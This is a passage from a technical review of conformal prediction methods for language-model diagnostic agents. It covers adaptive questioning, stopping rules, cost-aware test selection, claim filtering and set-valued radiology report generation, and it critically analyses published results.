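Suppose a developer calibrates on consultations with three randomly chosen questions. The answers reveal little, so the agent's probabilities stay moderate. The true diagnosis has a probability of at least 0.22 in 90% of cases, so the developer sets the cut-off at 0.22. In use, the agent chooses three more informative questions, and its probabilities become more extreme. The true diagnosis now has a probability of 0.80 in 80% of cases and 0.05 in the rest, so coverage falls to 80% even though the patient population has not changed. With other numbers, coverage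 could rise instead.

As with teams of agents, the remedy is to calibrate the whole procedure as it will run, including the rules for choosing questions and for stopping. But some agents use conformal thresholds to choose their questions, so they need the thresholds before they can run the consultations that would produce them. Developers can solve this by using one calibration set to build the questioning rule and a second to calibrate the finished agent. This requires more labelled cases, and neither of the two conformal questioning systems below uses a second set.

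Stopping causes a further problem. Suppose that prediction sets after the third question have 90% coverage across 1,000 patients, but the agent had already settled 600 easy cases after two questions. If coverage is 98% for those 600, it is 78% for the 400 patients still answering, who are the only ones whose third set is used.

### Conformal Information Pursuit

*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction sets to decide what to ask. It builds on information pursuit, an older method that picks the question expected to reduce entropy the most. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible answers. With four options, it ranges from zero when one answer is certain to 2 bits when all are equally likely.

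Calculating entropy requires good probabilities, which language models often lack. When Chan and colleagues had a model play 20 Questions, its entropy estimates stayed almost flat as it learned more, so they were little help in choosing the next question. The researchers replaced entropy with an upper bound based on the size of the prediction set:

H(Y | X) < b + (1 − α′) log E|C(X)|

H(Y | X) is the entropy of the true answer Y given the information X, and E|C(X)| is the average size of the prediction set. With n calibration cases, α′ is α − 1/(n+1). The constant b depends only on α, n and the number of possible answers m:

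b = h(α) + α log m − (1 − α′) log(1 − α)

Here h(α) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability α. Since b is the same for every question, the question with the smallest expected prediction set has the lowest bound, so the agent asks it.

Suppose three diagnoses remain for a patient with chest pain. Asking whether the pain gets worse lying down would leave either one diagnosis or three, with equal probability, for an average of 2.0. Asking whether it comes on with effort would leave two diagnoses if the patient says yes (a 30% chance) and one if the patient says no, for an average of 1.3. The agent therefore asks about effort. In the MediQ experiments, the agent estimated each average from 12 sampled cases.

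A question with a small upper bound isn't necessarily the best one, and the bound can be loose. With four options and an 80% coverage target, b is about 1.4 bits for a large calibration set. Once the average set has more than about 1.7 options, the bound exceeds the 2-bit maximum and is uninformative. Where the method works, it does so because average set size is a sensible way to rank questions.

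The inequality also requires coverage to hold for the exact history of questions and answers in the current consultation, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is intractable. Their version of 20 Questions has 85 fixed questions, which give more than 600,000 possible sequences of three, and the calibration set would need enough cases with each history. They instead use one threshold for each consultation length, calibrated on sampled histories. The questions in those histories are either chosen at random or suggested by the language model when prompted directly. The guarantee therefore holds on average over the sampled histories, not for the specific path the agent takes. The researchers leave control of the agent's actual errors to future work.

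In the 20 Questions experiments, with Llama-3.1-8B, free choice of questions and free-text answers, the method identified the animal 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the entropy-based version. With Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-small, it did no better than prompting the model for questions. These two models often guessed the animal early in the calibration games, and the correct guess then became part of the history. Every later calibration score was therefore close to perfect, which made the threshold extremely strict. In the test games, coverage was below the target in most rounds.

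### The MediQ results by specialty

Chan and colleagues then tested the method on three specialties in MediQ, with Llama-3.1-8B as both doctor and patient. They turned each hidden fact into a question, so every question the agent could ask had an answer in the record. The cases in each specialty were split equally between estimating set sizes, calibration and testing:

| Specialty | Cases | Calibration cases | Coverage target | Accuracy against the entropy version | Coverage |
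|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 290 | about 97 | 80% | Higher after every question | Met the target |
| Paediatrics | 217 | about 72 | 80% | Higher after every question | Met the target |
| Neurology | 108 | 36 | 70% | About the same | Below the target |

The researchers attribute the shortfall in neurology to the small calibration set. This is plausible. With 36 cases and a 70% target, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the 36 test cases add about as much random error again. To get more scores, the researchers drew 200 samples with replacement, so each neurology case appeared five or six times on average with different questions, but this doesn't add any patients. However, a small calibration set makes coverage vary more without by itself pushing the average below the target. The mismatch between random and chosen questions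 could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Even the good results in the other specialties should be interpreted cautiously. Coverage after a given number of questions counts only the cases that had stopped by then, which are probably the easier ones. The stopping rule also depends little on the size of the set. Ideally, the agent would continue until it expected a single diagnosis to remain whatever it asked next, but Chan and colleagues found that this rarely happens. Their agent instead stops when its estimates for all the remaining questions are nearly equal, which can happen with one diagnosis left or several.

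### CaRDI's loss and risk estimate

A smaller set is not always a safer one, which is the objection Zhou and colleagues raised with their example of reflux and acute coronary syndrome. Their planner, released in August 2026 and called CaRDI (Calibrated Risk for Diagnostic Interaction), returns a leading diagnosis and a list of diagnoses to keep under consideration. It judges the pair by a loss between 0 and 1:

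L = w × [1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0] + (1 − w) × Ω

The weight w is 0.5 on DDXPlus. Ω is the share of the reference differential missing from the list, with severe diseases counted double. Suppose the reference differential for a patient gives reflux a weight of 0.5, acute coronary syndrome 0.3 and chest-wall pain 0.2. Doubling the weight of acute coronary syndrome, the severe disease, makes the weights 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, or 1.3 in total. If the agent correctly names reflux but leaves out acute coronary syndrome, Ω is 0.6/1.3 = 0.46 and the loss is 0.23. If it leaves out chest-wall pain instead, the loss is 0.08.

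During a consultation the agent doesn't know the true diagnosis or the reference differential, so it estimates the loss from two sets of probabilities, one for how likely each disease is to be the main diagnosis and one for how much each belongs in the differential. Putting these into the formula gives an estimated risk R.

R is too low if the probabilities are overconfident, and this is where conformal prediction comes in. Zhou and colleagues ran 441 held-out cases with randomly chosen questions and recorded the residual L − R after each question, which is positive when the agent underestimated its loss. With α = 0.10, the correction q at each turn was the 398th smallest residual. The upper risk estimate is

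U = R + q, with q never below 0 and U never above 1.

If the residuals are exchangeable, the loss at a turn chosen in advance is at most U with probability at least 90%. This is split conformal prediction applied to the agent's error in estimating its own risk, rather than to a set of diagnoses.

### An ask-or-commit decision

CaRDI charges 0.02 for each question, on the same scale as the loss. It asks when it expects the question to lower U by more than the charge. Suppose reflux leads for a patient with chest pain after two questions, and the agent considers asking whether the pain comes on with effort. With invented numbers:

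| | Now | If yes (25% chance) | If no (75% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis | Reflux | Acute coronary syndrome | Reflux |
| Chance that it is wrong | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Weighted share left off the list | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Estimated risk R | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Correction q for that turn | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Upper risk estimate U | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Committing now has a value of 0.33. Asking first gives an expected risk of 0.25 × 0.21 + 0.75 × 0.16, or about 0.17, plus 0.02 for the question. The total of 0.19 is lower, so the agent asks. If the patient says no and the best remaining question would reduce U only from 0.16 to 0.15, the agent commits, because the expected reduction of 0.01 is smaller than the 0.02 added for asking.

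The real planner looks two questions ahead by simulating possible answers. Because q differs from turn to turn, the correction can change which question looks best. Zhou and colleagues replayed 205 decisions with an exact two-step search, and setting the correction to zero changed 17 of them.

### CaRDI's results on DDXPlus

The main test used 490 DDXPlus cases, three small language models and a limit of ten questions. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B, where BED-LLM and ACTMED are methods that choose questions by expected information:

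| Method | Leading diagnosis right | Questions asked | Errors on severe diseases | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 33.1% | 0 | 67.0% | 0.538 |
| Conformal Information Pursuit | 72.0% | 4.1 | 26.1% | 0.435 |
| ACTMED | 84.9% | 6.2 | 20.9% | 0.397 |
| BED-LLM | 87.4% | 4.0 | 8.7% | 0.442 |
| CaRDI | 96.4% | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.059 |

Going from 87% to 96% while asking fewer questions is a large gain, but most of it probably doesn't come from the conformal correction or the clinical loss. Zhou and colleagues also ran CaRDI with parts removed:

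| Version | Leading diagnosis right | Questions asked | Average loss | Omitted a severe alternative | Loss exceeded the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CaRDI | 96.4% | 3.6 | 0.059 | 29.9% | 6.9% |
| No conformal correction | 96.1% | 3.3 | 0.073 | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| Entropy in place of clinical risk | 96.6% | 4.0 | 0.075 | 39.0% | 9.3% |
| No separate probabilities for the differential | 95.4% | 3.4 | 0.177 | 49.4% | 36.8% |

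Every version is right at least 95% of the time. All of them use a table of how often each finding occurs with each disease, which Zhou and colleagues fitted on 100,000 other DDXPlus cases. The agent updates its probabilities from this table with Bayes' rule, treating findings as independent once the disease is known. The language model contributes only to the starting probabilities, where it has a weight of 0.02 and the fitted statistics have a weight of 0.98. This explains why three different language models gave accuracies between 96.1% and 96.7%. On DDXPlus, CaRDI is close to a traditional statistical diagnosis program. It was tested on patients from the same generator that supplied its statistics, whereas a hospital has no such table for its own patients.

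The correction makes the risk estimate more trustworthy. The loss exceeded the estimate in 6.9% of cases with the correction and 37.4% without it, against a target of at most 10%. Some of this improvement is automatic, because adding a positive margin to any estimate makes the loss less likely to exceed it. The correction also made the agent ask slightly more questions before committing, and the loss fell.

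CaRDI's average loss is low largely because its lists are long. It returned 15.2 diagnoses on average, almost a third of the diseases in the collection, while ACTMED returned 3.8. The loss penalises omissions but not length, so adding another disease can never increase it. When Zhou and colleagues limited both methods to three diagnoses, CaRDI's loss was only about 13% lower than ACTMED's, compared with 85% lower for the full lists. Even CaRDI's full lists omitted at least one severe disease that was in the reference differential in 30% of cases. A doctor would also have to decide which of the 15 or so diseases to test for, and the loss doesn't account for that work.

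CaRDI's ranking of the differential seems to be a real improvement. With the evidence and leading diagnosis held fixed and the list limited to five diagnoses, using separate probabilities for the differential reduced weighted omissions by about 31% compared with ranking diseases by probability and severity. Doubling the weight of severe diseases had a smaller effect, lowering their contribution to the omissions by 8.5% without changing accuracy or the number of questions.

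The 90% guarantee applies only at a fixed turn, but CaRDI chooses when to stop. It tends to stop when U is low, including when U is low by mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that calibration used random questions, while the deployed agent chooses its own. The 6.9% is a good result on these 490 cases, but for these reasons the theorem does not guarantee it for new ones.

On MediQ, where the language model has to interpret the answers itself, CaRDI's advantage was smaller. It was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the best rival, and both asked about six questions. When it stopped asking, its answer set contained the right option in 91.8% of cases, close to the 90% target. The loss there counted only wrong answers, and questions were free, so this test provides little evidence about severe omissions or cost.

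### A guarantee that survives early stopping

Statisticians have since found a way to keep coverage when an agent may stop at any stage. In *COINS*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) first measured the problem in a simulation with three stages of information and a target miss rate of 10%. With a separate 90% set at each stage, the first set missed the true answer in 9.9% of cases, but at least one of the three sets missed it in 21.3%. Conformal Social Choice has the same weakness, because its debate could stop on a wrong singleton in any round.

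COINS shares a single budget of exclusions among the stages. With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.10, the budget is 100 × 0.10 = 10. A clinic might spend six exclusions on the first stage, before a biopsy, and four on the second. For each candidate diagnosis, the method does the following:

1. It adds the new patient, with that candidate as the supposed diagnosis, to the 99 calibration patients.
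2. It removes the six patients whose diagnoses fit worst on the clinical findings alone.
3. From the remaining 94, it removes the four whose diagnoses fit worst once the biopsy results are in.
4. If the new patient is among those removed, the candidate leaves the prediction set at that stage.

When the candidate is the true diagnosis, the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99. The new patient's chance of being among the ten removed across both stages is therefore exactly 10%, so the agent can stop after either stage without losing coverage. An ordinary split of the error level, with 6% for one stage and 4% for the other, is also valid, but its sets are never smaller than those from COINS and are often larger. This is because the split can remove the same difficult patients at both stages, whereas COINS removes each patient only once.

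This is simplest when every patient goes through the same stages in the same order. Li and colleagues also give a version in which the first findings determine the next test, as long as the rule for choosing it is fixed beforehand. They leave learning that rule to future work. A language model that can ask free-form questions has far more possible branches than their two-stage version.

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the error budget among the turns of a language model that searches for documents. The sets must contain the right answer if the model has produced it, and otherwise a "can't answer" label. The paper tests the method on general question answering, not diagnosis.

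### Tests with prices

CaRDI applies the same 0.02 penalty to every question, although a biopsy is far more expensive and unpleasant than asking about a cough. Two studies from September 2026 come closest to evaluating conformal methods with priced medical tests.

Li and colleagues applied COINS to 366 dermatology patients with one of six diseases. A first assessment cost 1 unit, a biopsy cost 2 more, and failing to reach a single diagnosis after the biopsy added a penalty of 5. The average costs below follow from the published utilities:

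| Method | Missed the diagnosis at any stage | Average cost | Share of exclusions spent before biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 90% sets | 15.7% | 1.25 | – |
| COINS, equal split | 10.0% | 1.65 | 50% |
| COINS, tuned for low cost | 10.3% | 1.49 | 84% |
| COINS, tuned for small final sets | 10.0% | 2.85 | 5% |

The separate sets look cheapest because they break the 10% limit. Among the valid methods, the version tuned for cost made most of its exclusions early, so more patients got a single diagnosis without a biopsy. At these prices, at most about a quarter of patients can have had a biopsy. Tuning for small final sets almost doubled the cost because it left most exclusions until after the biopsy. Li and colleagues count an empty set as a decision and suggest replacing it in practice with the most probable diagnosis. Their model was a simple logistic regression on recorded features,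 not a language model.

The other study, *Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026), did use a language model agent. It tested a stopping rule called CROS on the records of 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain, with nine possible diagnoses. The agent, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, could request 12 kinds of test with different relative costs. After each result, a separate model estimated the chance that the agent's current diagnosis was wrong. CROS then accepted the diagnosis, let the agent order its next test, or passed the case to a human.

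CROS uses learn-then-test, a method related to building prediction sets, which fixes the whole stopping policy and then checks it on calibration patients. Wu and Rus required that at most 25% of the agent's own diagnoses be wrong and that the agent diagnose at least 70% of patients itself. Under one policy, the agent diagnosed 282 of the 367 calibration patients and got 48 wrong. If the policy didn't truly meet one of the requirements, results at least this good on that requirement would occur no more than about 0.2% of the time, so the policy would pass.

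This approach handles adaptive questioning better than a separate threshold for each turn, because the calibration patients go through the same process as new patients. It also limits the error rate among the cases the agent settles, which ordinary coverage doesn't do for singletons. But the calibration patients must be labelled, and even an agent that made no mistakes would have to diagnose 59 of them before a test at the 5% level could confirm an error rate below 5%, and 299 to confirm one below 1%.

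On the 367 evaluation patients, the results were:

| Stopping rule | Diagnosed by the agent | Wrong among those | Tests per patient | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own rule | 100% | 30.8% | 1.53 | 8.14 |
| CROS, a randomised mix of three policies | 78.8% | 16.9% | 0.68 | 5.57 |
| Lowest cost, with no error limit | 85.0% | 20.2% | 0.00 | 1.50 |

The costs include a charge for each case passed to a human. CROS nearly halved the error rate and ordered fewer tests, partly by passing a fifth of the patients to a human. The rule with the lowest cost ordered no tests and still made fewer errors than the agent alone.

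The tests helped this agent very little. When Wu and Rus made it diagnose every patient, it was wrong 28.3% of the time from the patient's history alone and 34.3% after all the tests. This may be partly because many of the tests it requested had no recorded result, though the agent still paid for them. In such a setting, knowing when to stop is valuable mainly because further testing makes the diagnoses less accurate. A stronger model might benefit more from each test.

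Wu and Rus call their findings exploratory because they had already seen the calibration and evaluation labels while developing the method. The randomised version also passed the requirements in only 6 of 20 repeated splits of the development data, while a simpler fixed policy passed in 15. Their work provides a workable design for an agent with priced tests and a guaranteed error rate, but a valid demonstration would require testing it on new patients.

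### Cost-aware diagnosis without a coverage guarantee

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is the best-known work on the cost of AI diagnosis, but it does not provide uncertainty guarantees. The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A language model with the full case file revealed findings only when the agent asked for them, and made up plausible results for tests missing from the published case. Each physician visit cost $300, and test prices came mostly from a US health system's price list.

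Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One maintains the differential, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. All the AI results below used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost configuration | 79.9% | $2,396 |
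| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases and could not look anything up, so the comparison with them is rough. The comparison between o3 and the low-cost panel is more informative. The panel was about as accurate as o3 for less than a third of the cost. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study couldn't measure how often the system finds diseases that aren't there.

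*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduced ACTMED, one of the methods compared with CaRDI above. A language model generates several possible results for each test and estimates the probability of disease after each one. A test's score is the average shift in that probability, measured by a standard distance between distributions, divided by the logarithm of the test's cost. Because of the logarithm, a $10,000 test needs to be only twice as informative as a $100 test to get the same score. ACTMED stops when it predicts that no remaining test would move the probability far enough towards the 50% threshold between a positive and a negative diagnosis.

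Both systems use the language model's own uncalibrated probabilities to decide when to stop. An overconfident model will underestimate the value of the next test and stop too early. MAI-DxO also commits to a diagnosis once its panel's certainty passes a threshold, and it gives one final diagnosis for every case. In its low-cost configuration, about a fifth of those diagnoses were wrong, and the study sets no error limit that a doctor could use to decide when to order another test or take over the case.

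## Tests on free-text answers and radiology reports

Nearly all the conformal methods described so far choose from a list, such as the options of an exam question or the 49 diseases in DDXPlus. But doctors write their conclusions in sentences, and so do many diagnostic agents. With free text, split conformal prediction would have to score every possible text and return all those that pass the threshold, which would be an endless collection of mostly reworded copies. In practice, a system can only use texts the model has generated, which may not include an acceptable one. Someone also has to define "acceptable", because two correct reports on the same X-ray rarely use the same words.

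Researchers have developed two ways to work without a list. A system can split one answer into claims and delete the doubtful ones, or it can generate several answers and return a set that probably includes an acceptable one.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced claim filtering, which works roughly as follows:

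1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. The system gives each claim a confidence score. A common choice is to have the model answer the same question several more times and count how often the claim recurs.
3. For each calibration question, annotators mark every claim as true or false. The system records the highest score among the false claims, because deleting everything up to that score would remove all of them.
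4. The system sorts these n recorded scores and takes the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold.
5. In a new answer, it deletes every claim whose score is at or below the threshold.

The remaining text contains no false claims with probability at least 1−α, by the same rank argument as before. An answer with no text left counts as correct.

Suppose a patient asks about burning chest pain after meals, and the threshold is 0.80. With invented scores:

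| Claim | True | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux often causes burning pain after meals | Yes | 0.96 | Yes |
| Antacids usually relieve it | Yes | 0.91 | Yes |
| Pain that spreads to the arm or jaw can mean a heart attack and needs emergency care | Yes | 0.74 | No |
| Reflux never causes pain at night | No | 0.62 | No |

The filtered answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success, but the patient no longer gets the warning about a heart attack. The guarantee limits only the false claims that remain, so the filter can remove any number of true ones. Warnings are especially easy to lose when claims are scored by how often they recur across the model's answers, because the model may include a warning in only some of them.

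Deleting a claim can also change the meaning of the text around it. If an answer recommends ibuprofen except for people with a stomach ulcer, and the filter removes only the exception, the remaining advice is unsafe for those people. In *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) point out that claim filtering is practical only for texts made up of distinct claims with little coherence between them.

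With a high target, the filter can delete almost all of an answer. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) gives the example of a four-sentence answer from GPT-3.5-Turbo on how often people need the shingles vaccine, which lost nearly all its content at a 90% target. Cherian and colleagues therefore let the target vary between questions so that about 70% of the claims survive, and report the target with each answer. The vaccine answer then stays almost complete, but its target is 63%, so the chance that it contains a false claim may be more than one in three. The reported targets are calibrated in the older sense of the word. For example, among similar questions, 70% to 80% of the answers with a reported target in that range contain no false claims.

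Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, keep the target fixed and try to delete fewer claims. In their method, MACI, three large language models each assign a probability that a claim is true, and the system takes a weighted average. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities in that order, keeping claims as long as the product stays above the threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps the first three claims. If errors in different claims are independent, the product estimates the probability that all the kept claims are true, which is the probability the guarantee covers.

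Noh and colleagues compared the three methods on MedLFQA, a collection of long answers to medical questions. All three came within about one percentage point of every target, but they kept very different shares of the claims:

| Target | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues, fixed target | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

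The gaps probably depend on the set-up, since Cherian and colleagues measured 24% for their own baseline at a 90% target. MACI is still a clear improvement, but at that target it deletes half of the claims, and up to one filtered answer in ten can still contain a false one. The share of claims kept also doesn't show which ones were deleted. One answer in the study, which compares the antidepressant amitriptyline with the sedative alprazolam, contains two false claims and a true claim that alprazolam is more likely to cause dependence. A filter could delete all three and still meet the guarantee.

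As with diagnoses, a single threshold can work less well for some groups than for others. At the 80% target, the original method succeeded for only 73% of the answers at the highest risk of false claims. MACI, which computes a threshold for each group, reached 80%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine, where one shared threshold was too strict for answers about inventions and too lenient for those about landmarks.

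Group thresholds don't help if new questions are harder than the calibration questions. When Noh and colleagues created such a mismatch, MACI's success rate at the 90% target fell to between 82% and 88%, depending on the group. Reweighting the calibration questions raised it to between 89% and 94%, but reduced the share of claims kept in the middle-risk group from 55% to 27%.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

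The alternative to trimming one answer is to generate several. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the rule for when to stop:

1. The model generates a candidate answer.
2. The system rejects the candidate if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise it adds the candidate to the set.
3. The system calculates its confidence in the whole set, for example from the best quality score in it.
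4. If this confidence reaches the stopping threshold, or the model has used up its allowance of samples, the system returns the set. If not, it goes back to the first step.

This procedure has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping, but ordinary conformal prediction can set only one. Quach and colleagues therefore choose all three together with learn-then-test, the method behind the CROS stopping rule. This gives a guarantee with two levels, for example 95% confidence that at least 80% of new sets will contain an acceptable answer.

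A simple case shows how many samples this might take. If every sample has the same chance p of being acceptable, independently of the others, the number needed for an error level ε is

k = ⌈log ε / log(1 − p)⌉.

If each sample independently has probability p = 0.4 of being correct, five samples are enough to include a correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε = 0.90. In practice, extra samples help much less, because a model that misreads an X-ray once will often misread it again.

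Quach and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They counted a generated report as acceptable if CheXbert, a program that labels reports for 14 conditions, gave it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report.

In one of their cases, the radiologist described probable scarring at the top of both lungs and the base of the left lung. The model's first report described a partly collapsed left lower lobe and a deformed vertebra, and the second described signs of past asbestos exposure. The third mentioned scarring only at the top of the right lung. CheXbert's labels don't distinguish left from right, so the third report passed and the set counted as a success.

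The guarantee therefore depends on the acceptance check. Quach and colleagues prove that it still holds for the real standard if every answer the check accepts meets that standard. CheXbert can't meet this condition if it accepts reports that name the wrong lung. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) uses a looser check on the same collection, requiring only 12 of the 14 labels to match, so a report could pass without mentioning a collapsed lung. Its guarantee is otherwise closer to what a doctor needs, because it concerns the share of approved reports that are acceptable, rather than whether a set contains at least one acceptable report.

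The check also takes a lot of work if doctors have to do it. Conformal language modeling checks every sample for every calibration case, up to 20 per case in these experiments. Kladny and colleagues developed a successor, SCOPE-Gen, that needs far fewer checks. It generates a set of samples, then removes near-duplicates with one filter and low-quality samples with another. Each stage has its own threshold, set by ordinary conformal prediction on separate calibration cases. If 96% of the initial sets contain an acceptable report, and each filter keeps an acceptable report in 97% of the sets that still have one, the final coverage is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 90%.

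SCOPE-Gen needs fewer checks for calibration because each threshold depends only on when the first acceptable report appears, and the checker can stop there. On MIMIC-CXR, with 600 calibration cases and a 70% target, it needed 4.2 checks per case instead of 20. If a radiologist took one minute for each check, this would reduce the work from 200 hours to about 42. Its sets also averaged 7.4 reports instead of 14.4. However, about a fifth of the calibration attempts failed because the model, built on the small and old GPT-2, wrote acceptable reports too rarely. The earlier method failed slightly more often.

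### When sampling cannot reach the target

A calibration attempt has to fail if the model almost never produces an acceptable answer for some patients, because no threshold can select a report that doesn't exist. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate in advance which targets are out of reach. They fix the number of samples per case and count the calibration cases in which none is acceptable. If there are m such cases out of n, the minimum risk level is

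α_min = m / (n + 1).

Suppose a clinic has 99 calibration cases and the model writes 20 answers for each. In 14 cases, none of the 20 is acceptable, so the minimum risk level is 14%. Even returning all 20 answers to every patient would give coverage of only about 86%, so the method makes no promise at a 90% target. At an 80% target, it finds a threshold in the same way as conformal risk control and promises that at least 80% of the sets will contain an acceptable answer. (To be exact, the formula for the threshold needs an error level of at least 15% here, since it allows for one more failure.)

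A clinic that wants 90% then has to improve the model, draw more samples, accept a looser definition of a correct answer, or pass cases to a human. Li and colleagues found that drawing more samples lowers the minimum risk level, but by less and less.

The minimum risk level is only an estimate. If the model really fails on 20% of patients and the clinic allows 15% errors, there is about a 9% chance that 99 calibration cases will include few enough failures for the method to proceed. The promised 85% coverage would then be impossible, whatever set the system returned.

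Li and colleagues tested the method on six question sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA without their answer options, using five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Coverage usually met or exceeded the target when the error level was above the minimum, and fell short when it was below. They counted an answer as correct if an automatic measure of its sentence similarity to the official answer reached a cut-off, usually 0.7. This measure may accept a different disease with a similar name, so the results reflect similar wording more than correct diagnosis.

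### Radiologists judge the reports

Finding out what these guarantees mean to a doctor requires comparing the reports with the images, which Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) did in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. They took one imaging study from each of 293 MIMIC-CXR patients and had MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model, write ten reports per study. Two radiologists then evaluated all ten reports and the original for 97 of the studies.

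Under the researchers' CLARITY criteria, the radiologists assessed each report in 12 categories, such as pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), heart outline and bones. For each category, they marked whether the finding was relevant and whether the report was correct, incorrect or silent about it. A report was acceptable if it got every relevant category right. A report that missed a pneumothorax would therefore be unacceptable, but one that invented a trivial bone change might still be acceptable.

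By this standard, 39.4% of the generated reports were acceptable, and 30 of the 97 original reports were unacceptable. Any check that treats the original report as the truth will therefore sometimes penalise a generated report for correct findings.

The strict CheXbert check, which required all 14 labels to match, accepted too few reports for useful calibration. Kontogeorgis and colleagues replaced it with an F1 score, which combines the share of a report's positive findings that match the original with the share of the original's findings that the report includes. They accepted any report scoring at least 0.4. This threshold is very lenient. If the original lists an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, a report that lists only the enlarged heart and wrongly adds pneumonia scores exactly 0.4 and passes.

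The score also did not correlate positively with the radiologists' judgements. Across the 97 studies, the rank correlation was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.09).

In the main conformal test, the researchers calibrated on the other 196 studies with this CheXbert check and then measured coverage on the 97 studies by the radiologists' standard. They used conformal language modeling and the generation stage of SCOPE-Gen, without its filters. Each method decided when to stop either from the number of reports or from the best quality score:

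| Target | Method | Coverage according to radiologists | Reports per set, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen, number of reports | 67% | 5.0 |
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen, best score | 68% | 4.7 |
| 70% | Conformal language modeling, number of reports | 75% | 9.6 |
| 70% | Conformal language modeling, best score | 76% | 9.9 |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen, number of reports | 53% | 2.0 |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen, best score | 54% | 2.2 |
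| 55% | Conformal language modeling, number of reports | 77% | 10.0 |
| 55% | Conformal language modeling, best score | 67% | 8.1 |

The targets are low for medicine, but a target of 90% could not have been met. Only 77% of patients had an acceptable report among their ten, so the minimum risk level was about 23%. Five reports gave 67% coverage, compared with the 92% expected if each report had an independent 39.4% chance of being acceptable. Coverage was lower because the failures were concentrated in patients for whom the model repeatedly produced unacceptable reports.

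Conformal language modeling reached both targets mostly by returning nearly everything. SCOPE-Gen's sets were much smaller, but when it used the number of reports to decide when to stop, it produced the same number for every patient, so a doctor could not tell from a set's size whether the case was uncertain.

SCOPE-Gen's coverage came within three points of both targets, but this was probably luck, since the CheXbert check doesn't track the radiologists' judgement. When the researchers raised the F1 cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6, SCOPE-Gen's coverage at the 55% target rose from 53% to 70% with the number-based rule, and its sets grew from two reports to six. At the 70% target, neither method could produce a usable set with the higher cut-off.

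Kontogeorgis and colleagues also calibrated directly on the radiologists' judgements. They randomly divided the 97 studies into 77 for calibration and 20 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. They called a run valid if it produced a finite set:

| Target | Method | Valid runs out of 100 | Coverage in valid runs | Reports per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen, number of reports | 100 | 73% | 8.6 |
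| 70% | SCOPE-Gen, best score | 31 | 62% | 5.5 |
| 70% | Conformal language modeling, number of reports | 6 | 64% | 8.9 |
| 70% | Conformal language modeling, best score | 3 | 65% | 8.0 |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen, number of reports | 100 | 60% | 3.1 |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen, best score | 100 | 56% | 3.1 |
| 55% | Conformal language modeling, number of reports | 48 | 72% | 7.8 |
| 55% | Conformal language modeling, best score | 55 | 70% | 7.8 |

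At the 70% target, three of the four versions failed in most runs. A minimum risk level of about 23% leaves little room below the permitted 30%, and 77 calibration studies are too few to measure the difference reliably. The averages for these three versions cover only the successful runs, and two of the versions had six or fewer.

Coverage in the successful runs was also below 70%, probably because a run is more likely to succeed if its calibration studies happen to be easy. All the splits draw on the same 97 studies, so the harder ones are then left for the test. A hospital that kept redrawing its calibration set until the method worked would have a similar problem.

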